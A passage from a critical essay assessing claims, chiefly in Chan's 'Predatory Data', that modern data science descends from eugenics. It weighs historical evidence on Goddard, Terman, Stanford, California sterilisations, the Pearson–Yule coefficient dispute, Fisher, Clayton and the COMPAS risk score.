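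Goddard found the result hard to believe. He dropped some questions, which brought the figure down to about 40 percent, and stated that he had not studied immigrants in general. He also thought deprivation was a more likely explanation than heredity, in which case there was little to fear about the immigrants' children. This complicates Chan's use of him as an example of someone who treated intelligence as inborn, though he had taken that view of American families.

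Goddard reported that deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350 percent in 1913 and 570 percent in 1914, compared with the average of the previous five years. He attributed the increase to doctors who had come to believe in mental tests. He had an interest in saying so, but his claim supports Belyaev's summary of Chan, in which the testing substantially increased deportations.

Chan goes further in her article for Political Research Associates, writing that Goddard helped make such tests a requirement of the 1917 immigration act and that his data "helped guarantee" racial quotas in the acts of 1917 and 1924. The 1917 act did exclude feeble-minded people, but the test it introduced was a reading test, which immigrants could take in their own language. Congress did not set quotas until 1921.

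Scholars disagree about whether intelligence tests influenced the Immigration Act of 1924. The psychologist Leon Kamin, in *The Science and Politics of I.Q.* (1974), and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), argued that they did. Their main evidence was the army's tests of First World War recruits, on which men born in southern and eastern Europe had low average scores. Restrictionists cited those scores in the years before the vote. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein replied in *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (1983). They went through the congressional record and found that test results came up only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, when a speaker criticised them, and that the committees called none of the leading testers as witnesses.

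Herrnstein was a prominent defender of intelligence testing, but anyone can check this search of the public record, and it makes it hard to claim that test scores decided the vote. It doesn't rule out that eugenics had an influence in other ways. Johnson's committee had appointed Harry Laughlin, superintendent of the Eugenics Record Office, as its expert on eugenics. Laughlin surveyed prisons, asylums and other institutions, compared the number of inmates from each nationality with that group's share of the population, and presented the differences as evidence of bad heredity. Poverty, age and recent arrival could all produce such differences. The eugenicists' statistics reached Congress mainly through Laughlin and Trevor, and much less through Goddard.

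### Jordan and Lewis Terman

Stanford does not feature prominently in Chan's argument. Her article does not mention it, and neither Publishers Weekly nor Belyaev lists it among the universities she discusses in the book. In *Palo Alto* (2023), the journalist Malcolm Harris makes the best-known argument for Stanford's importance.

David Starr Jordan was Stanford's president from 1891 to 1913. In *The Blood of the Nation* (1902) he argued that a country's heredity decides its future, and he opposed war largely because he thought it ruined a nation by killing its strongest men before they had children. From 1906 he chaired the American Breeders' Association's committee on eugenics, whose tasks included publicising "the menace to society of inferior blood". The committee is a documented link between Jordan and the people who then built the Eugenics Record Office, because Davenport was a leading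 member. In October 2020 Stanford removed Jordan's name from its psychology building because of his leading part in the eugenics movement.

Jordan's appointments also connect him to intelligence testing. He brought Ellwood Cubberley, who had studied at Indiana University while Jordan was its president, to Stanford to teach education. Cubberley hired the psychologist Lewis Terman in 1910. According to *Eugenics, Environmental Ruin, and Surveillance*, The Nation's 2023 review of *Palo Alto*, Harris presents Cubberley as a eugenicist who wanted schools to blend foreign-born children into "the American race". Harris argues that Stanford's educators wanted to find and promote gifted children and to segregate "degenerates", "promoting inequality as the only policy compatible with nature".

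Terman published the Stanford–Binet test in 1916. It adapted a French test by Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who had designed it to find schoolchildren in need of help. The tester gives a child tasks that Terman had arranged by the age at which most children could do them, and works out the child's mental age from the ones the child completes. The score is then:

IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

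A ten-year-old who performs like an average eight-year-old has an IQ of 80. Terman set his standards by testing about a thousand American-born children in ordinary Californian schools. A low score therefore showed that a child was behind those children, but not why.

Terman's *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916) is the Stanford document that most directly supports Chan's general thesis. He predicted that intelligence tests would bring tens of thousands of people "under the surveillance and protection of society", and that this would end in "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness". He proposed to collect data on a whole population, supervise those who scored low and stop them from having children.

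### California's sterilisation records

California put part of Terman's programme into practice. Its 1909 sterilisation law predated his IQ test, but staff at state institutions later used IQ scores when they recommended patients for sterilisation. Jordan and Terman both belonged to the Human Betterment Foundation in Pasadena, which promoted the state's sterilisation programme from 1928 and published statistics on its results.

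The institutions' own paperwork now provides the best evidence of what they did. Route Fifty's *A Long-Lost Data Trove Uncovers California's Sterilization Program* (2017) reports that the historian Alexandra Minna Stern found the main collection in 2007, after she had published a book on eugenics in the American West based on a patchwork of records. The collection includes thousands of forms recommending patients for sterilisation, with details such as diagnosis, age and family history.

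Nicole Novak, Stern and colleagues analysed more than 17,000 of these forms in a 2018 paper, *Disproportionate Sterilization of Latinos Under California's Eugenic Sterilization Program*, identifying Latino patients by their Spanish surnames. In the institutions, Latina women were 59 percent more likely to be sterilised than other women, and Latino men 23 percent more likely than other men. This supports Chan's point that the programme affected groups unequally. But she overstates this when she says its victims were largely working-class, Latina, Indigenous and Black women, since many were men and many were white. *Racialization and Reproduction* (Kaniecki, Novak and colleagues, 2023) examines how the programme treated Asian immigrants, a group that connects it to the earlier history of exclusion.

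### From Stanford to Silicon Valley

Harris traces Silicon Valley back to the Palo Alto farm where Leland Stanford, the railway magnate who founded Stanford University, bred and trained racehorses. Stanford hoped his method would produce champions faster than usual, but it injured many animals. According to The Nation, Harris calls this the "Palo Alto System" and sees the same interest in potential and speculative value in the university's testing of children and later in its technology companies. The system is a good metaphor for venture capital, but investors don't need Stanford's example to think of backing many companies in the hope of a few great successes.

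The people involved provide firmer evidence. Lewis Terman's son Frederick became a radio engineer and then Stanford's dean of engineering and provost. He encouraged his students William Hewlett and David Packard to start their electronics company, won military research contracts for the university and helped bring technology firms to its land. He also encouraged William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, to set up a semiconductor company nearby, which Shockley did in 1956. Eight of Shockley's employees left the next year to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel.

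Each of these steps is well documented, but the people involved passed on engineering knowledge, money and contacts rather than eugenic ideas. Frederick Terman didn't need his father's theory of intelligence to teach radio engineering. Shockley's employees left because they couldn't stand his management, and they took a method of making transistors with them. Lewis Terman's researchers had tested Shockley as a boy for a famous study of gifted Californian children, but he scored too low to be included.

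Shockley did become a notorious eugenicist. After joining Stanford's engineering faculty in 1963, he argued that Black Americans were genetically less intelligent than white Americans and proposed paying people with low IQs to be sterilised. Fairchild was already a major manufacturer by then, so these campaigns can't explain how the industry began. They do show that one of its founders held eugenic views and that his Stanford professorship gave him a platform for them. The record therefore connects the two Termans and Shockley through family, campus and industry, but it doesn't show that eugenics influenced the electronics.

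Chan's own evidence about technology leaders comes from what they say today. Belyaev reports that she quotes a Silicon Valley manifesto that calls technology an unconditional engine of progress and regulation a catastrophe. He compares this with the social Darwinists' belief that the strong should dominate unhindered. The comparison is loose, because one can oppose regulation without believing anything about heredity. A journalist's article about the book, republished in part by the Center for Genetics and Society, has a stronger example. When a user of X suggested that students at historically Black institutions have lower IQs, Elon Musk replied that it would take a plane crash killing hundreds of people to change "this crazy policy" of diversity hiring. Pearson used the same reasoning in 1925 when he judged individual Jewish immigrants by the supposed average of their group.

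## How far do historians and reviewers support the line from eugenics to data science?

Historians agree that Galton, Pearson and Fisher were committed eugenicists, but disagree about whether eugenics only motivated their statistical work or also shaped the mathematics. In *Statistics in Britain 1865–1930* (1981), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie made the main case that it shaped the mathematics. *Hereditary Genius*, a review of the book published the same year by the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, quotes its thesis that eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". If MacKenzie is right, people who know nothing about eugenics may still be using tools that it shaped.

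### Pearson and Yule on two-by-two tables

MacKenzie's main example is a quarrel between Pearson and his former student Udny Yule. They disagreed about how to measure the association between two traits when the data shows only whether each person has a trait or lacks it. Suppose a teacher sorts 100 pairs of brothers into "quick" and "slow":

| | Younger brother quick | Younger brother slow |
|---|---|---|
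| Elder brother quick | 40 | 10 |
| Elder brother slow | 20 | 30 |

Yule's coefficient, Q, compares the products of the two diagonals:

Q = (40 × 30 − 10 × 20) / (40 × 30 + 10 × 20) ≈ 0.71

Q is 0 if the traits are unrelated, and 1 if, for example, no quick boy has a slow younger brother. Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, illustrated the need for such a measure with smallpox. In a Sheffield epidemic, 95 percent of vaccinated patients and 50 percent of unvaccinated patients recovered. In a milder epidemic in Leicester, the figures were 99 and 88 percent. The gap between the two groups is four times as large in Sheffield, but in Leicester it could not have exceeded 12 points, because only 12 percent of unvaccinated patients died. Q is similar for the two cities, at 0.90 and 0.86.

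Pearson assumed that a continuous quantity lies behind each label. In the example, quickness would follow a bell curve and the teacher would draw a line across it. Pearson's coefficient, now called the tetrachoric correlation, is the correlation between the two hidden quantities that would produce the four counts. The full calculation is laborious, but there is a good approximation, with a, b, c and d as the counts read along the rows:

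r ≈ cos[π / (1 + √(ad/bc))] = cos[π / (1 + √6)] ≈ 0.61

Pearson's choice suited the study of heredity. He could measure height in inches but not eye colour or conscientiousness, and he wanted to compare how strongly people inherit each of them. Q is on a different scale from an ordinary correlation, whereas the tetrachoric coefficient is on the same scale if the assumption about bell curves holds. Pearson used the tetrachoric coefficient in his study of schoolchildren, as the mathematician Aubrey Clayton notes in *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics* (Nautilus, 2020), and it allowed him to claim that siblings resemble each other as much in temper as in physique. Yule worked on vaccination and poor relief and did not need to make such comparisons. MacKenzie's doctoral thesis, *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925*, suggests that "divergent social interests" produced the quarrel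 and kept it going.

One of Yule's two objections was that some categories have no underlying continuous variable, since people who have died of smallpox are "all equally dead". Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied, in a paper of almost 200 pages, that death and recovery measure the severity of the attack, which is continuous.

Yule could test his other objection. If the assumption holds, the coefficient should be about the same wherever one divides the table. Yule divided Pearson's table of fathers' and sons' eye colours in sixteen ways and got values from 0.27 to 0.58, where Pearson had reported 0.55. For brothers, Pearson had reported 0.52, but Yule put the true correlation at slightly less than 0.28. He found the same fault in Pearson's lecture on the schoolchildren, which gave 0.54 for brothers' eye colour as the average of four divisions of the table. By Yule's estimate, the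 single division that Pearson had used in an earlier paper would have given 0.64. The close match between physical and mental traits therefore depended partly on how Pearson chose to divide each table.

Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, tries to reconcile the two sides. He compares Pearson's tetrachoric coefficient with phi, the ordinary correlation between the labels coded as 0 and 1, which Yule also defended. For the brothers above, phi is 0.41. Ekström proves that if the row and column totals are fixed, each coefficient determines the other, and they always have the same sign. He concludes that the choice hardly affects the result of an analysis. That is true for testing whether two traits are associated, but Pearson's argument about heredity depended on how strongly they are associated, and for his own smallpox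 data phi is 0.3 and the tetrachoric coefficient is 0.6.

The episode shows that Pearson's coefficient suited his work on heredity and that he trusted it too much. It is weaker evidence that he invented it because of eugenics. He also used the coefficient to study the coat colour of horses, a diphtheria treatment and, in 1904, the effects of inoculating soldiers. According to the James Lind Library's *A statistical note on Karl Pearson's 1904 meta-analysis*, he was cautious about the inoculation data because careful men might have been more likely to volunteer, and he proposed an experiment in which every second volunteer would be inoculated. Edwards points out that MacKenzie himself claims only a "match" between Pearson's beliefs and his social interests, not that one caused the other.

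The episode also has little to do with machine learning. Yule's Q depends only on ad/bc, now called the odds ratio, which is 6 in the example. Logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, estimates odds ratios. Pearson's coefficient is now used mainly in psychology and studies of twins.

### Pearson's two laboratories

The historian Eileen Magnello rejects MacKenzie's account of Pearson. In *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, she writes that scholars have wrongly assumed that eugenics motivated him to create new statistical methods. Her paper *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics* compares the work of the two laboratories he ran at University College London. About a dozen researchers in the Biometric Laboratory used his statistical methods, sometimes spending five or six years on one inquiry. He took over the Eugenics Laboratory in 1907,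 reluctantly and as a favour to Galton. Its staff mainly drew up family pedigrees (more than 500 in the first two years) and calculated death rates, using correlation only as a supplement. After a year, Pearson told Galton that if both eugenics and biometry closed down, he would turn to astronomy.

Magnello also answers MacKenzie on the tetrachoric coefficient. The coefficient is valid only if both hidden quantities follow a bell curve, and she argues that many of the variables Pearson studied would not have met this condition. But Yule's work on eye colour shows that Pearson used the coefficient even where the condition failed. Magnello also can't use the way Pearson divided work between his laboratories after 1907 to explain why he wanted the coefficient, because he published it in 1900 and gave the lecture on schoolchildren in 1903.

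She is more convincing about how Pearson's statistics began. Even Clayton, who disagrees with her about eugenics, reports that the zoologist Raphael Weldon's measurements of crab shells led Pearson to ask how to tell whether data follows a bell curve. This was a question about evolution, and Pearson's interest in it did not depend on eugenics.

### Fisher and the renamings of 2020

MacKenzie made a smaller claim about Fisher. He conceded that the explanation for what was new in Fisher's statistics "must, in general, be sought elsewhere" than in eugenics, but still thought eugenics had led Fisher to his career. Edwards, a former student of Fisher's, calls this claim about his career "probably false". Fisher spent his school mathematics prizes on books by Darwin and other naturalists, and Edwards thinks his eugenics grew out of his science. The historian Richard Evans (2020) takes nearly the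 opposite view, that Fisher's statistics were "closely integrated" with eugenics. That description fits Fisher's 1918 paper on heredity much better than his field trials of fertiliser.

In 2020 several institutions withdrew honours from Galton, Pearson and Fisher. University College London took Galton's and Pearson's names off its buildings and lecture theatres. The Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies retired its Fisher award and lecture, and the Society for the Study of Evolution renamed its Fisher Prize. Fisher's Cambridge college decided to remove a window showing a Latin square, a grid he used to plan experiments.

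The geneticist Walter Bodmer and six colleagues defended Fisher in the journal *Heredity* in 2021. They did not dispute that he was a eugenicist but argued that he wanted to benefit society, that he favoured voluntary sterilisation, and that the charge of racism was unfair. All seven were trustees of the Fisher Memorial Trust, and Bodmer had been Fisher's student. But many of the "feeble-minded" people Fisher wanted to sterilise lived in institutions and could not easily refuse. He also objected to a UNESCO statement on race in 1952 because he believed that human groups differ in their innate mental capacities.

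A university can decide whom to honour without judging whether their mathematics is sound. *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that the methods "hold up just fine" once the racism is removed.

### Clayton on correlation

Clayton (2024), in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, argues that eugenics affected the statistical methods themselves. In Clayton's view, people easily mistake correlation for causation because correlation "was made that way intentionally". Eugenicists wanted to recommend selective breeding but had no experiments to show that it would work. By citing correlations, they could suggest a cause while appearing only to report the data.

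He has good examples of the double standard. Pearson wrote that science should describe and not explain, then explained his correlations by heredity. Fisher found a correlation between the sizes of mothers' and daughters' families and called it "unequivocal confirmation" of inheritance. But late in life, as a paid advocate for the tobacco industry, he insisted that the correlation between smoking and cancer might not be causal.

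These examples show that eugenicists misused correlation, but they don't show that it was designed for misuse. Clayton himself writes that Galton began by looking for causes and dropped his explanation of regression when the data contradicted it. Pearson became professor of applied mathematics at University College London in 1884 and took the Galton chair of eugenics in 1911, after most of his important statistical work. Clayton wrongly says that the Galton chair was the only academic post Pearson held there.

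In the 2020 essay, Clayton extends the argument to significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. He writes that statisticians first developed them to identify racial differences. Pearson looked for two races in measurements of skulls from German graves, but he also worked on Weldon's crabs. Significance testing is also much older. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot calculated that chance could hardly explain why more boys than girls had been christened in London every year for 82 years.

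*The ideologues* (2022), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, says that Clayton's history is wrong and that it would be insane to give up such tests because of it. In his later essay, Clayton asks only that people use correlation more cautiously than its inventors did, which is sensible whether or not his history is right.

The origins of regression show that statistical methods have a more mixed history than many statisticians assume. Mao (2026), in *How statistical is eugenics?*, recalls that he long thought of regression and correlation as abstractions that emerged from the logic of probability theory.

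Clayton links eugenics to the present by describing most machine-learning models as "sophisticated correlation engines", which find associations in their training data whether or not these reflect causes. This fairly describes many prediction systems, but prediction without a theory of causes predates eugenics. Eighteenth-century insurers already set premiums from tables of past deaths without a theory of why people died.

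### Earlier books and Belyaev's review

Other books had already drawn similar lines, although Chan's publisher also presents *Predatory Data* as the first to draw such a direct one. In a chapter on correlation and eugenics in *Discriminating Data* (2021), Wendy Hui Kyong Chun argues that systems trained on past correlations help make the future repeat the past. *How Data Happened* (2023), by Chris Wiggins and Matthew Jones, traces data from eighteenth-century states through Galton and Pearson to wartime codebreaking and online advertising. It treats eugenics as one influence among several, which fits the evidence better than a single line does. Chan's book is more original in its material, because she gives the registers and photographs of immigration control a central place.

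Belyaev also credits Chan with being the first to set out the connection in such detail. He praises the range of her sources but says she jumps between periods, so the link between Victorian England and Silicon Valley isn't always clear. He would have liked more on countries outside the English-speaking world and on undemocratic governments.

He says a conservative critic might object that her term "techno-eugenics" is too broad, and then defends her. He argues that all her examples involve strengthening the "best" people at the expense of the "superfluous", which he considers the core of eugenics. His definition is too broad because it leaves out heredity and reproduction. A selective school that spends more on its strongest pupils would meet it, even if its teachers believed that ability came entirely from practice.

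Belyaev largely accepts Chan's history, including her overstatement of Goddard's results at Ellis Island. He also writes that people originally used statistical techniques to justify social hierarchies, which overlooks astronomers' earlier use of them.

MacKenzie, Edwards and Magnello all wrote decades before Chan's book, so they were judging the general claim of a lineage from eugenics, not her version of it. Their dispute is about statistical theory, whereas most of her evidence is about immigration records.

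### COMPAS and the step to present harm

COMPAS, the court risk score that Chan cites, is a useful test of whether eugenic origins explain the harm data systems do today. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that such a score meant much the same for both groups, since about 60 percent of the people who received one in each group reoffended.

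Both findings were correct, which is possible when groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a court flags 60 percent of future reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags go on to reoffend. If 50 people in a group of 100 reoffend, the court flags 30 of them and 20 others, so it wrongly flags 40 percent of those who do not reoffend. If only 40 in 100 reoffend, it flags 24 of them and 16 others, so it wrongly flags 27 percent of those who do not. Black defendants in Broward County had a higher rate of recorded reoffending, which may partly reflect where police patrol and whom they arrest. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that an imperfect score can't avoid this kind of conflict when the groups' rates differ.

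This explanation of the unequal errors doesn't involve eugenics, and the errors don't depend on a particular formula. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people recruited online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of the defendants that omitted race. The recruits' predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, and the recruits too wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants.

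COMPAS also has a closer precursor than any of Galton's work. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons on 21 factors to predict who would succeed on parole.

The COMPAS questionnaire asks whether a defendant's parents have been in prison, and eugenic field workers collected the same information. They treated it as evidence of bad heredity, while COMPAS uses it as one predictor among many. That difference may not matter to the defendant, since a parent's record counts against the child either way. The resemblance supports Chan's comparison, but showing that the question descends from eugenics would require evidence of where the designers got it.

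### The Hull-House maps

Chan's own counterexample, the Chicago settlement house Hull-House, makes it harder to argue that data methods carry their makers' purposes. In 1893, government investigators went door to door in the surrounding neighbourhood, and Hull-House residents turned the answers into two maps, one colouring each lot by its occupants' nationality and the other by families' weekly wages. The technique closely resembles that of San Francisco's hostile 1885 map of Chinatown, but Hull-House used its maps to argue for better working conditions, housing and schools.

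Chan can reply that colouring a map is only part of a method. Belyaev reports that she contrasts the Hull-House workers, who lived in the neighbourhood and felt responsible to it, with a big-data culture of observing people from no particular standpoint. The Hull-House workers also published essays on the causes of poverty alongside the maps. If "method" includes who collects data, on what terms and for whose benefit, it does reflect its makers' purposes. But others can copy the technique without the rest. The sociologist Mary Jo Deegan has argued that the University of Chicago's sociologists built on Hull-House's approach when they mapped the city's neighbourhoods. One of them, Burgess, also scored prisoners for parole.
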